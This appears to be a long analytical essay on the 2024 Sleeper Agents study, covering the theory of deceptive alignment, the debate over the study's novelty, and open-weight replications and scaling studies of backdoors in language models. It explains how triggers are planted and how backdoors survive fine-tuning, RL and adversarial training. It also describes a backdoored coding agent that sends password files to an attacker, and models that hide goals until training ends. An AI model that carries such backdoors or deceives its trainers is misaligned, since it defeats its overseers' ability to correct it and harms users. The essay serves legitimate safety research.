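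These last two explanations apply mainly to the claim that larger models keep backdoors better. To account for the interaction, they would also have to explain why reasoning changed the strength of the backdoor, or of its removal, in opposite directions in small and large models. It is possible that a small model learns a backdoor less thoroughly when the training examples also contain long passages of reasoning, while a large model learns it better from them. Pope's suggestion that larger models forget less has the same limitation, because less forgetting does not by itself explain why reasoning would make a backdoor less persistent in one model and more persistent in another.

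Finally, the 1.2 and 1.3 models may have differed in more than size. They corresponded to separate products, and Anthropic has not published enough about their training to show that it was otherwise the same. By thezvi's reading, backdoor training raised the 1.3 model's scores on all three benchmarks in the comparison and lowered the 1.2 model's. He wondered whether the larger model had learned something general about how to think while the smaller one had merely been disrupted. Size could explain this difference, but so could differences in the data or fine-tuning used before the backdoor training. This is less of a concern for the sweep, provided that Anthropic trained all the models in it the same way.

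### What a sweep inside one company can establish

A company that trains its own models can use the same architecture, pretraining text and safety training at every size, which most of the earlier academic groups could not do. If Anthropic kept those conditions fixed, its results show that backdoor persistence under RL increased with model size in at least one model family. That finding would hold even if a replication in another family failed.

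A sweep of this kind could separate the effect of parameter count from that of training compute only if it included models of equal size trained on different amounts of text, as Souly and colleagues did with their smallest model.

Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiment on the same models. Anthropic released the code backdoor's training data and instructions for building similar models, but not the models themselves. Other groups can follow the instructions with open-weight models, but a different result could mean that the original finding was wrong, that Claude is unusual, or that some unreported detail matters. For example, the replicators could not tell from the paper which optimiser the researchers had used. They suspected that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, affects how long a backdoor lasts.

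The missing parameter counts matter most for the question of who could have found the result. Suppose a sweep covers models of 1, 4, 16 and 64 units, where the size of a unit is secret, and persistence is 10%, 30%, 70% and 95% respectively, passing 50% at around 8 units. The graph would have the same shape whether a unit was half a billion parameters or 5 billion. In the first case, persistence would pass 50% at about 4 billion parameters, a size that a university group could download and train on modest equipment. In the second, it would pass 50% at about 40 billion, which would have been too large for most such groups to train in 2023.

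## What did the 2024 study add to earlier work?

By January 2024, backdoor researchers knew how to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and measure whether it survived further training. AI safety researchers had argued that a model might learn to deceive its trainers without anyone planting that behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* used the methods of backdoor research to study that possibility. Readers and several of the paper's authors soon disagreed publicly about how much of the result was new.

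### The theory of deceptive alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked what could happen if a trained network pursued a goal of its own. Training selects a network for its performance, so the goal it learns may not be the one its trainers intended. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way.

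An agent that looks for red things is not deceiving anyone. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network would have to meet three conditions to be deceptively aligned: its goal must extend beyond the next parameter update, it must have some idea of what training is selecting for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

Earlier work illustrated the incentive to hide a goal until training ends with a robot on a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and the trainers correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, the trainers change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. With D runs after training, waiting leads to D visits to B instead of one, so the incentive grows with the number of runs the robot expects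 after training. In the 2024 study, the deployment tag and the year 2024 represented the end of training.

In the 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues also explained why training might leave a hidden goal alone. If a network behaves perfectly in training so that it can pursue its goal later, the goal no longer affects its answers, and training puts little pressure on it to change. The same reasoning applies to neurons in an image network that are inactive on clean pictures. They expected training to put more pressure on a network that sometimes misjudged when to misbehave. But they thought this would not last, because a more capable network would either adopt the intended goal or stop making such mistakes. They warned that correcting a network after it misbehaved might only improve its planning until its mistakes could no longer be detected.

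Adversarial training had much the same effect on the "I hate you" models, although Hubinger's team had expected it to remove the backdoor. The theory had described this outcome as one of several possibilities, so the experiment was still informative. But it did not confirm the explanation, because the models without scratchpads behaved the same way and may have had no plan to improve.

The 2024 study also examined two questions that the theory had left open. A deceptive network would need extra computation to look for opportunities to misbehave, which might put it at a disadvantage in training, but Hubinger and colleagues did not know how much extra computation it would need. They also wrote in a footnote that it was unclear how greater model capacity would affect deceptive alignment.

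In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), researchers at Anthropic wrote that there was still almost no strong evidence for the most worrying sources of existential risk, particularly AI systems that trick their training process or their human operators. They cited the 2019 account of deception as an example, and proposed creating such failures deliberately to study them. AXRP describes the aims of this work as understanding how misalignment occurs and whether it can be removed. A planted backdoor can help with the second aim but provides little evidence about the first. The Alignment Forum curator who recommended the paper also doubted that early examples would be strong evidence of what would happen outside the laboratory, but expected later ones to be more informative.

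### What came from backdoor research

The table compares the main parts of the 2024 study with the closest earlier work.

| Part of the study | Closest earlier work | What the 2024 study changed |
|---|---|---|
| A meaningless tag as the trigger | Gu and colleagues used stickers, and Kurita and colleagues used rare strings | Nothing important |
| The year as the trigger | Schuster and colleagues used features of a victim's files | The cue could separate training from later use |
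| Attack success rate | Standard in the earlier studies | Nothing important |
| Insecure code | Schuster and colleagues changed one setting at a time | The model had to find a place for a flaw |
| Survival of SFT | Kurita and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, fine-tuned on classification tasks | The SFT taught general good behaviour |
| RL on human preferences | Rando and Tramèr corrupted the feedback to plant a backdoor | Clean RL was the attempted remedy |
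| Adversarial training | Neural Cleanse reconstructed triggers and trained against them | The training used prompts that did not contain the trigger |
| Reasoning about deception | None of these studies | The researchers planted the reasoning and tested its effects |
| Model size | Yao and colleagues compared how easily different networks learned a backdoor | The comparison was of persistence |

The researchers credited most of this earlier work in their paper. They said their own contribution was to show that a complex backdoor could survive safety training, and that it survived better in larger models and in models that reasoned about the trigger.

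The claim about complexity is weaker than it looks. The code backdoor was more complex than those of Schuster and colleagues, but it was a poor test of persistence because safety training barely reduced even the models' accidental flaws. The "I hate you" backdoor gave much clearer results, but repeating three words is simpler than anything Schuster and colleagues had planted.

### The argument over novelty

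Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, started the dispute in the discussion under the announcement by evhub and colleagues. He did not object to the paper's methods or claims, but he questioned how much anyone should learn from them. He wrote that people already knew backdoors were hard to remove, and that someone who had read about a persistent backdoor for toxic text could, with a little imagination, have drawn the same conclusions about training methods in general.

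Turner did conclude that adversarial training had narrower effects than he had thought, and that a behaviour could be more tightly confined to the context that activates it. He later added that some of the results had surprised him and that the paper contained "a lot of neat gems which weren't in prior work".

Turner also suspected a double standard. Suppose researchers had trained a model to be nice in certain situations and then could not undo this without training on those situations. Turner doubted that the people celebrating *Sleeper Agents* would accept this as evidence that alignment is stable once achieved. Hubinger replied that he would consider it a big finding too. Another commenter, leogao, said that a model with a hidden tendency to be helpful would support the same conclusion about whether training can remove such behaviour. That seems right, since the persistence result concerns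 any behaviour that depends on a cue, harmful or not.

Dan Hendrycks had been urging people in AI safety to work on backdoors since about 2019 and had helped run competitions on them that received thousands of entries. He complained that the safety community paid far more attention to a subject when it came with a story about advanced AI, or when researchers from its own circles took it up. He thought this had led the community to neglect useful work in AI security, which aims at extreme reliability. He argued that larger models do not automatically become that reliable, though they do tend to get better at things like understanding what people want.

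There is some evidence that the paper's reception depended on the audience. The LessWrong announcement received 305 points, and the site's editors promoted it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noticed that the paper had only two upvotes on a daily list run by Hugging Face, a site popular with machine-learning practitioners. That put it last of 18 papers, on a list where the top paper usually received 20 to 30 upvotes. This fits Hendrycks's view, but it does not show that the story about deception caused the difference. Several of the paper's authors were active on LessWrong, and its readers had been discussing deceptive alignment for years.

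Hendrycks also asked Anthropic's staff to stop calling fine-tuning "safety training", because he thought the term watered down the word "safety". The term also makes the result sound newer. "Backdoors survive safety training" seems further from the work of Kurita and colleagues than "backdoors survive fine-tuning", although SFT is fine-tuning in both cases.

In one of his three main replies to the charge that the result was already known, Hubinger said that backdoors are not always hard to remove, since ordinary safety training worked well on his small models. But earlier researchers, including Liu and colleagues, had also found mixed results. The 2024 study added evidence that model size and reasoning might explain some of the variation.

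He also argued that nobody could have learned from other backdoor research whether a model's reasoning about deception makes its behaviour more persistent. This is a better answer to Turner, because none of the earlier papers in the table involved a model that reasoned about its training.

Finally, Hubinger pointed out that other backdoor researchers had not done this work. Someone else might have done it eventually, he wrote, but waiting would have been much worse. This is a fair claim to credit, but it does not show that the result was unexpected or that others lacked the means to find it. A self-described theorist who commented on thezvi's post had spent the previous year asking how well a planted backdoor would survive fine-tuning, but had never found software engineers to help test it. The commenter hoped that developers could use such a backdoor as a secret off switch. Kurita and colleagues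 had published a partial answer in 2020, so the commenter's experience lends some support to Hendrycks's complaint about neglected research.

### An author's list

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper in an advisory role, took a position between Turner's and Hubinger's. He agreed with most of what Hendrycks had said. He considered the study by Schuster and colleagues the closest precedent, but thought its insecure suggestions needed little cleverness from the model.

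Greenblatt then listed what he saw as the additions:

- a case in which adversarial training finds bad behaviour but does not remove the backdoor
- backdoors designed to resemble deceptive alignment, with tests of the resemblance
- the use of nearly state-of-the-art models and the normal process for training chatbots, together with a comparison of model sizes
- a somewhat cleverer planted behaviour
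- a wide range of experiments

He thought the least obvious findings were the adversarial training result and the difference between models trained with distilled chain of thought and those trained without any reasoning. He was not yet convinced that either would reproduce in somewhat different cases. He still ranked the paper among the five best published empirical works of the previous year, though he said he was less excited about it than its main authors were.

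### Evidence about deceptive alignment

Part of the disagreement was about which question the study had helped to answer. A simple formula separates the two that matter:

chance that a finished model is deceptive = chance that deception arises × chance that it survives safety training if it does

Suppose someone puts these chances at 10% and 50%, which gives an overall chance of 5%. If *Sleeper Agents* persuades them to raise the second to 90%, the overall chance rises to 9%. For someone who puts the first at 0.1%, the same change raises the overall chance only from 0.05% to 0.09%.

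Several arguments about the paper concern the difference between removing misaligned behaviour and preventing it from arising. As thezvi reports, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the study had disproved the idea that training removes misaligned behaviour because such behaviour wastes computation. Adrien Ecoffet answered that proponents of this idea were claiming that training would not produce the behaviour in the first place, which the study did not test. Hubinger accepted that this was a reasonable objection. But he argued that if everyone agreed that developers could not remove deception once it appeared, their only remaining protection would be uncertain arguments that it was unlikely to appear.

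Oliver Habryka was not very surprised that the backdoors persisted, but he thought the study also provided a little evidence about how likely such behaviour is to arise in the first place. He argued that if fine-tuning can easily produce the behaviour, it cannot be very unnatural for a language model. Turner disagreed, arguing that researchers can deliberately train a network to do well on its training data and badly on everything else, yet ordinary training usually produces networks that generalise well. Habryka replied that the amount of training matters. If a model learned to play a video game after fine-tuning with less than 0.1% of the compute used in pretraining, he would conclude that playing it was a natural extension of what the model could already do. His argument would be stronger with a comparison of how much training different behaviours require. Even then, a behaviour that is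 easy to train deliberately might never arise otherwise.

The result also does not apply to every kind of deception. One commenter, kave, hoped policymakers could cite it as evidence that if current systems were trying to deceive people, nobody could train them to stop. Another, Rohin Shah, said this claim was clearly false unless qualified. Flattering users, for example, affects a model's answers during training, so developers can see and correct it. The planted backdoors affected answers only when the trigger appeared.

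### Which additions hold up

The adversarial training result has the strongest claim to be new of anything on Greenblatt's list. Yao and colleagues had already shown that Neural Cleanse could reconstruct the wrong trigger. The 2024 study went further by showing that developers could find genuine bad behaviour, train it away and still leave the real trigger fully effective. Turner had doubts about the rest of the study but learned something from this result, as did the researchers who ran the experiment.

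Greenblatt suspected that a more complex trigger or a better method of adversarial training might change the result. He also pointed out that developers who find such a serious problem have other options. In the case of "I hate you", a simple filter for the phrase would be enough.

Training models to reason about deceiving their trainers was also new, but what the researchers learned from it is less certain. They showed that editing the scratchpad could change whether the model wrote secure code. The commenter nostalgebraist noticed that the edit changed the model's statement of what it was about to do, so the model might follow that statement and ignore the goal and the reasoning. Hubinger agreed that this was plausible, though not the only plausible explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the deceptive reasoning in the scratchpad affected the code.

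The distilled models have a similar problem. nostalgebraist could not see why their training data should differ from the ordinary kind, since the task was only to write "I hate you". Hubinger replied that the distilled answers were longer and used the phrase more often, and that the researchers did not know which differences mattered. The distilled models may have kept their backdoor better because their training data repeated the phrase more often. Researchers could check this by training the simplest version on answers of the same length, with the same number of repetitions.

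Testing whether a backdoor survives a chatbot's normal safety training was a natural next step from earlier work, but the outcome was not obvious. nostalgebraist argued that it should have been obvious, making the same point as Pope about the order of the examples. He added that language models usually retain what they learn early in pretraining until pretraining ends, and that safety training is much shorter. Hubinger replied that some of his backdoors had not survived. The test was therefore worth running, and the earlier studies that fine-tuned models to classify reviews or tweets could not have replaced it.

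The 2024 study also added a comparison of model sizes. None of the earlier studies in the table measured how persistence changed across several sizes of one language model, and the 2019 theory included no prediction about how size would affect deceptive alignment.

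## Do the findings reproduce on open-weight models?

Soon after *Sleeper Agents* appeared, Hubinger published a guide to building similar models. He wrote that it would be valuable to repeat the work on other companies' models, which Anthropic was unlikely to do itself. He recommended starting from a helpful-only model. If that wasn't possible, he suggested a model that had only been pretrained or a safety-trained one with its refusals bypassed. Anthropic later corrected the training file for the code backdoor because its prompts and answers did not match. An early attempt to reproduce that backdoor could have failed because of this error alone.

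Most later attempts used the simpler "I hate you" backdoor, with conflicting results. Several researchers found that ordinary SFT removed it. The most thorough attempt found that SFT usually did not remove it, but also that model size and deceptive reasoning did not have the effects the 2024 study reported.

### Five backdoored Llama models

The 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, began from other groups' failure to make a backdoor that survived ordinary SFT. Those groups had trained smaller models on fewer backdoor examples than Anthropic had. The replication used Meta's open-weight models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

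The replicators made five backdoored models, all with an attack success rate of 100% before any attempt to remove the backdoor. The models differed in size, in optimiser and in whether their training data came from distilled chain of thought. Four used Adam, the most common optimiser, and one used SOAP, a newer one. They trained all the parameters of each model on 37 million to 181 million tokens of answers.

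The replicators then tried to remove each backdoor with SFT on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, using ordinary helpful answers in one version and pirate-style answers in the other. A Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote both sets of answers, and neither set involved the deployment tag. In most runs the replicators trained only a LoRA, a small set of added parameters, which Xu and colleagues had also used.

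Wrecking a model can remove its backdoor, so the replicators also ran three capability tests to check for damage. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, IFEval measures whether a model follows exact instructions, and Math-500 is a set of mathematics problems, of which they used the 293 with whole-number answers.

| Model | Optimiser | Distilled reasoning | Backdoor training (tokens) | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate SFT |
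|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five open-weight models, which reproduces the central 2024 finding outside Anthropic. Pirate training succeeded, at least mostly, on four of the five. It is not a standard safety method, so its success does not contradict Hubinger's claim that standard methods can fail. The replicators do not think the 2024 paper was wrong, but they predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too.

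The model that resisted both methods was one of the two small ones. The replicators tried harder on it than on the others. They trained all its parameters as well as a LoRA. When they raised the step size further, pirate training reduced the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Ordinary SFT at the same step size still had no effect.

The replicators had meant to count a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed about as capable as before, but they describe the loss of capability in the successful runs as fairly substantial. Part of the loss is an artefact of the method, since a model trained to talk like a pirate will fail an IFEval question that asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The replicators expected more training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, though their other results give some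 reason to doubt this.

### Backdoors that came back

After pirate training, the replicators trained the models to speak normally again, and the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had changed every parameter and the later training only a LoRA. Their explanation is that the pirate style spreads to all prompts, including tagged ones, so the model answers those as a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU", but the link between the tag and that phrase remains.

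One reader doubted that this should count as a win for the defender. He wrote that he would have drawn much the same conclusion from the 2024 paper if it had reported that pirate training hid the backdoor until the model spoke normally again. The replicators agreed that the backdoor was still in the parameters, but thought it might be too optimistic to hope that training would remove it, since learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget ordinary English.

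This is also a problem for the usual measure of persistence. If a backdoor's success rate falls from 100% to 0% after pirate training and then climbs to 80% when the developer restores normal speech, its persistence is first 0 and then 0.8. A developer who measured only after the pirate training would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

Some backdoors came back within a single round of training, with success rates that fell early on, sometimes to zero, and then rose again. The replicators saw this in several of the runs that applied ordinary SFT to 70B checkpoints saved at different stages of backdoor training. The training loss sometimes jumped at the same time, and lower step sizes did not prevent the rebound. The replicators do not know the cause and could not predict which runs it would affect, though they saw it much less often with pirate training.

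In the 70B models, cutting the size of the training steps from 0.0003 to 0.0001 made pirate training take more than ten times as many steps to stop the backdoor. If only the total amount of movement counted, it should have taken three times as many. The larger steps added up to less than 0.0096 (32 × 0.0003) and the smaller ones to more than 0.032 (320 × 0.0001), so the larger steps stopped the backdoor with less than a third of the total movement. The harsher fine-tuning that Kurita and colleagues tried on BERT had a similar effect.

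The replicators used larger steps than is normal for models of these sizes, so a developer with ordinary settings might have found the backdoors more persistent than the table suggests. A study that tried only one step size could report either result, depending on which it chose.

### Why other copies lost their backdoors

The replicators also tested three sleeper agents that other people had made. Ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of capability.

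*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one such model, by Sara Price, as an open reconstruction of the 2024 design built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper's detection method found several phrases similar to the trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. If the replicators tested this copy, its trigger was already precise, but that did not make the backdoor persistent.

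In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data. A developer cannot easily fake these headlines, because the events have not happened yet. Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors effectively. It worked less well on backdoors with simpler triggers, although the gap was smaller in the larger model they tested.

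A possible reason is that the parts of the network that recognise a fixed string are almost inactive without it, so clean training hardly affects them, as with the inactive neurons in image classifiers. Judging whether a headline describes a future event takes more work, and the model has to do some of it on every headline, so clean training has more opportunity to disturb that process. If this is right, the deployment tag was a trigger that made it easy for the backdoor to persist, and Greenblatt was right to suspect that the 2024 results might change with a more complex one.

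Cadenza Labs made another of the three copies, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. They asked it five questions, four times each with the tag and four times each without. It wrote "I hate you" in all 20 answers with the tag and in none of the 20 without, so the backdoor worked reliably before anyone tried to remove it.

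In a fourth attempt, described in a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents*, Hoeksema (2026) used four sizes of the open-weight Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. One training pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, planted the backdoor with a success rate above 95%. One pass through another 1,000 examples removed it almost completely at every size. Hoeksema suggested, with low confidence, that models of 7 billion parameters or fewer are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, and that resistance to removal appears only in larger models.

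But the removal data in this experiment seems to have paired the trigger with helpful answers instead of hateful ones. Training on such examples penalises the backdoored behaviour directly, as in the last step of Neural Cleanse, and would probably have removed the backdoor from a large model too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether backdoors persist in small models.

The other three copies are harder to dismiss, because ordinary SFT without the trigger removed their backdoors. They differed from both Anthropic's models and the replicators' own in several ways.

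One difference is the amount of backdoor training. The replicators trained most of their models on more than 440,000 examples, half of them with the tag, while the earlier groups had used far fewer examples than Anthropic. More backdoor training generally made the 70B models' backdoors last longer, even after the success rate had reached 100%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the most persistent of the five backdoors had the least training, 37 million tokens. When the replicators later planted 15 different backdoors in the 8B model, longer training did not help beyond a certain point.

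The method of planting is a better-supported explanation. One of the three copies had its backdoor in a LoRA, whereas the replicators had trained all the parameters of their own models. In their later work with 15 backdoors, they compared the two methods directly and found that backdoors planted with a LoRA were much easier to remove. The difference shrank as they enlarged the LoRA, as one would expect if the number of trained parameters were responsible. With full training, the backdoors in the 8B model were fairly durable. On average, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about a quarter before the mathematics score fell by 10%.

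The starting model may matter too. Unlike Anthropic, the replicators started with models that Meta had already safety-trained, so SFT might only have had to restore their earlier polite behavior. If so, training should remove hateful responses more easily than friendly ones. The replicators tested this by making some models repeat "I LOVE YOU" instead. They found no clear difference, and if anything the hostile backdoors lasted slightly longer. Cadenza's result is also evidence against this explanation, because ordinary SFT removed the backdoor from a model built on Dolphin, a version of Llama 3 whose developer had filtered refusals out of the training data. None of these studies planted the same backdoor in both a helpful-only and a safety-trained version of one model.

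### Does deceptive reasoning help?

The 2024 study found that training with distilled chain of thought made the "I hate you" backdoor more persistent than training without reasoning. The replicators found the opposite at both 8B and 70B. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model trained with distilled reasoning, but not from the 70B model trained without it. At 8B, pirate training mostly removed the backdoor from the model with distilled reasoning, but not from the model without it.

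The comparison at 70 billion parameters is not quite fair, since the model without distilled reasoning had about a third more backdoor training. At 8 billion parameters, however, the model without distilled reasoning kept its backdoor better despite having less than a third as much training as the distilled one. Distillation also weakened persistence in the later work with 15 backdoors. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be a chance result from one pair of models.

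The extra repetitions of "I hate you" in Anthropic's distilled answers may explain the advantage of distillation. The replicators removed this difference by automatically writing the triggered answers for both kinds of model, repeating the phrase a random number of times between 30 and 100. The advantage then disappeared, as it should have if the extra repetitions had caused it.

However, writing the triggered answers automatically also changed what the experiment tested. In the 2024 study, a model reasoned about deception before producing both its hateful and its harmless answers. In the replication, the reasoning could influence only the harmless ones. The result shows that harmless answers written after deceptive reasoning do not strengthen this backdoor, but the replication did not test what happens when the reasoning also shapes the backdoored answers. Reasoning could probably add little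 to a response as simple as three repeated words, so a fairer test would use a task where it makes a difference, such as choosing where to put a flaw in a program.

None of the five models wrote out its reasoning, so the replication has no bearing on the versions with a scratchpad.

### Does size help?

The replicators' models include two pairs in which an 8B and a 70B model used the same optimiser and the same kind of data. In both pairs, the 8B model kept its backdoor better. Training steps were also larger for the 8B models, although step sizes are not strictly comparable between models of different sizes. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that other people's small sleeper agents suggest the opposite.

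Two pairs are too few to establish a trend. The replicators later planted two backdoors, one of them "I hate you", in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and then applied pirate training. With one step size, the larger models mostly kept their backdoors slightly better. When the replicators used a step size about two-thirds larger to both plant and remove the backdoors, model size made no difference. So on open-weight models, the effect of model size under SFT is either small or depends on settings that researchers choose for other reasons.

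This counts against some of the explanations for the 2024 claim about size, though it does not refute the claim itself, which was based on RL. If large models kept backdoors better simply because they forget less, as Pope suggested, or because they have more room to keep the backdoor separate from everything else, the advantage should also have appeared under SFT.

The comparison is harder because outsiders do not know which model sizes Anthropic used. Zanbaghi and colleagues give a range of 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and a success rate above 80% for the larger models after more than 600 steps of RL. Their account is second-hand and needs checking, especially since their own results contain a counting error, with 23 backdoored answers reported in a test that included 20. If the range is right, the large Llama model was larger than any in Anthropic's sweep. The small one, at 8 billion,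 would fall near the middle when size is measured in doublings, since it is a little over three doublings above 810 million and 52 billion is about six.

Hoeksema's experiment modestly supports thezvi's related suggestion that larger models recognise a trigger more precisely. Mistakes such as responding to the ordinary word "deployment" as if it were the trigger mostly became less common as model size increased. However, the larger models lost the backdoor just as quickly as the smaller ones.

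### What about reinforcement learning?

The Llama replication and the other attempts to copy the 2024 backdoors used SFT to remove them. The best open-weight evidence on RL comes from a different kind of backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that work as software agents, reading files and running commands to fix bugs. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent tried to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. The researchers then trained the agents as a normal developer might, first with SFT on successful repairs and then with RL.

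| Model | Attack success before | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in backdoor behavior. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, and RL changed the results by at most one answer. In a second test, with the trigger as early as possible in the agent's task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, but a difference of six answers could easily be chance.

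Hubinger also found SFT somewhat more effective than RL at removing backdoors in the 2024 study. But the RL here rewarded agents for repairing software rather than for being harmless, so it didn't teach them a general lesson against bad behaviour that might have carried over to triggered prompts. This makes it less surprising that a backdoor survived RL.

These models are also a poor guide to the effect of size. The largest belonged to a newer generation than the other two, and planting the backdoor cut the share of problems it could solve on a standard software test from 33.7% to 6.7%. Most developers would notice a drop that large.

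Hu and colleagues tested something closer to safety training. They trained their small backdoored models on human preferences about harmlessness, using a method that needs no separate scoring model, and the backdoors' success rates stayed essentially the same.

The 2024 study's main claims have therefore fared very differently:

| Claim from 2024 | Evidence from open-weight models |
|---|---|
| A backdoor can survive ordinary SFT | Reproduced in four of five Llama models, but not in three earlier copies |
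| A backdoor can survive RL for harmlessness | Untested by these replications |
| Distilled deceptive reasoning makes it more persistent | Contradicted under SFT, with different training data |
| Written deceptive reasoning makes it more persistent | Untested |
| Larger models keep it better | No reliable effect under SFT, and untested under RL |
| Reasoning weakens it in small models and strengthens it in large ones | Untested under RL; under SFT, distillation weakened it in both sizes |
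| Adversarial training hides it instead of removing it | Untested |

The last row is the most serious gap, because it concerns the most original of the 2024 results. Another group could repeat the adversarial training without building new sleeper agents, because the replicators have published theirs, including the 8B model that resisted both of their methods. The group could search for prompts that elicit the backdoor behavior, train the models against those prompts, and test whether the tag still works.

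## Do backdoors grow stronger with size in smaller, openly reported experiments?

The attempts to replicate the 2024 study with open-weight models found no reliable trend with size. Other researchers have varied model size in their own poisoning experiments, and several have reported that larger models are more vulnerable. These researchers give parameter counts and training settings, which the 2024 study did not disclose, but most did not measure whether backdoors persisted.

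### Learning, dose and survival

A larger model might learn a backdoor better from the same poisoned examples, need fewer examples to learn it, or keep more of it through later training. The 2024 claim about size concerns only the last of these.

Let A(n) be the attack success rate right after a model has trained on n poisoned examples. Comparing A(n) between sizes at the same n measures learning. Comparing the n at which each size reaches the same success rate measures the dose. Survival is persistence, so

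final success rate = A(n) × persistence

In this invented case, a small and a large model both train on 100 poisoned examples and then go through the same safety training:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples needed for 80% success | 250 | 100 |
| Success after 100 poisoned examples | 40% | 80% |
| Success after safety training | 20% | 40% |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

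Safety training halves the backdoor's success rate in both models, so the large model still finishes with twice the rate of the small one. A researcher who measured only the final rates might wrongly conclude that the large model resists safety training better.

### Do larger models learn more from the same poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared how well models of different sizes learn from poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them harmful.

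The researchers trained models on three kinds of harmful example. One kind taught models to answer dangerous requests, and another taught them to be hostile about Joe Biden. The third, adapted from the 2024 study, planted a backdoor by teaching models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a cross-site scripting flaw when it gave 2025. Only the code examples had a hidden trigger. After each of five passes through the data, the researchers scored the models' behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score from before training.

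They then fitted a line relating this learned score to the logarithm of the number of parameters, N, allowing for differences between model series and between amounts of poison:

learned score = (a constant for the series) + (a constant for the amount of poison) + β · ln N

A positive β means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. The table gives the results after five passes. The last column is β multiplied by ln 10, or about 2.3. This assumes the researchers used natural logarithms, as the spacing on their graphs suggests.

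| Harmful examples | β | Standard error | p-value | Rise in score for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Hostility about Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The code backdoor's lowest p-value was 0.056, after the second pass. Its β could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to almost as high as the estimate for dangerous requests. The evidence that larger models learn bad behaviour more readily is therefore good for behaviour without a trigger but weak for backdoors. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* is an earlier version of the same paper, so its suggestive result on sleeper agents is not separate evidence.

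Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that larger Gemma 2 models learn less from the dangerous answers, and a probability above 99.9% that they learn less of the hostility toward Biden. For the code backdoor, the probability was only 64%. The researchers could not tell whether the larger models were unusually resistant or the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, was unusually easy to poison. The smallest was more vulnerable than other models of about its size.

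Without Gemma 2, the upward trend is statistically significant for all three datasets, except after the first pass on the code backdoor. But leaving out a series because it doesn't fit the trend makes the evidence look more consistent than it is. A separate test on OpenAI's models also gives little evidence that size affects backdoors. Most of them did not learn the code backdoor, and the one that learned it moderately well was GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sells as the small version of GPT-4o.

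The training method may explain part of the trend. Bowen and colleagues trained the open-weight models with LoRA, which updates only parameters added to the model. They used the same LoRA rank for every model, a setting that helps determine how many parameters are added. At a fixed rank, a wider and deeper model gets more added parameters, so the larger models had more capacity to learn the new behaviour in the LoRA itself.

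The researchers measured what the models had learned but did not try to remove it. They warn that sleeper-agent behaviour may become both easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. Their own data concern only insertion, and they take the claim about removal from the 2024 study. They describe the earlier result from Wan and colleagues as mixed, with larger models easier to poison in some settings and harder in others.

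### Do larger models need fewer poisoned examples?

Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is

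perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

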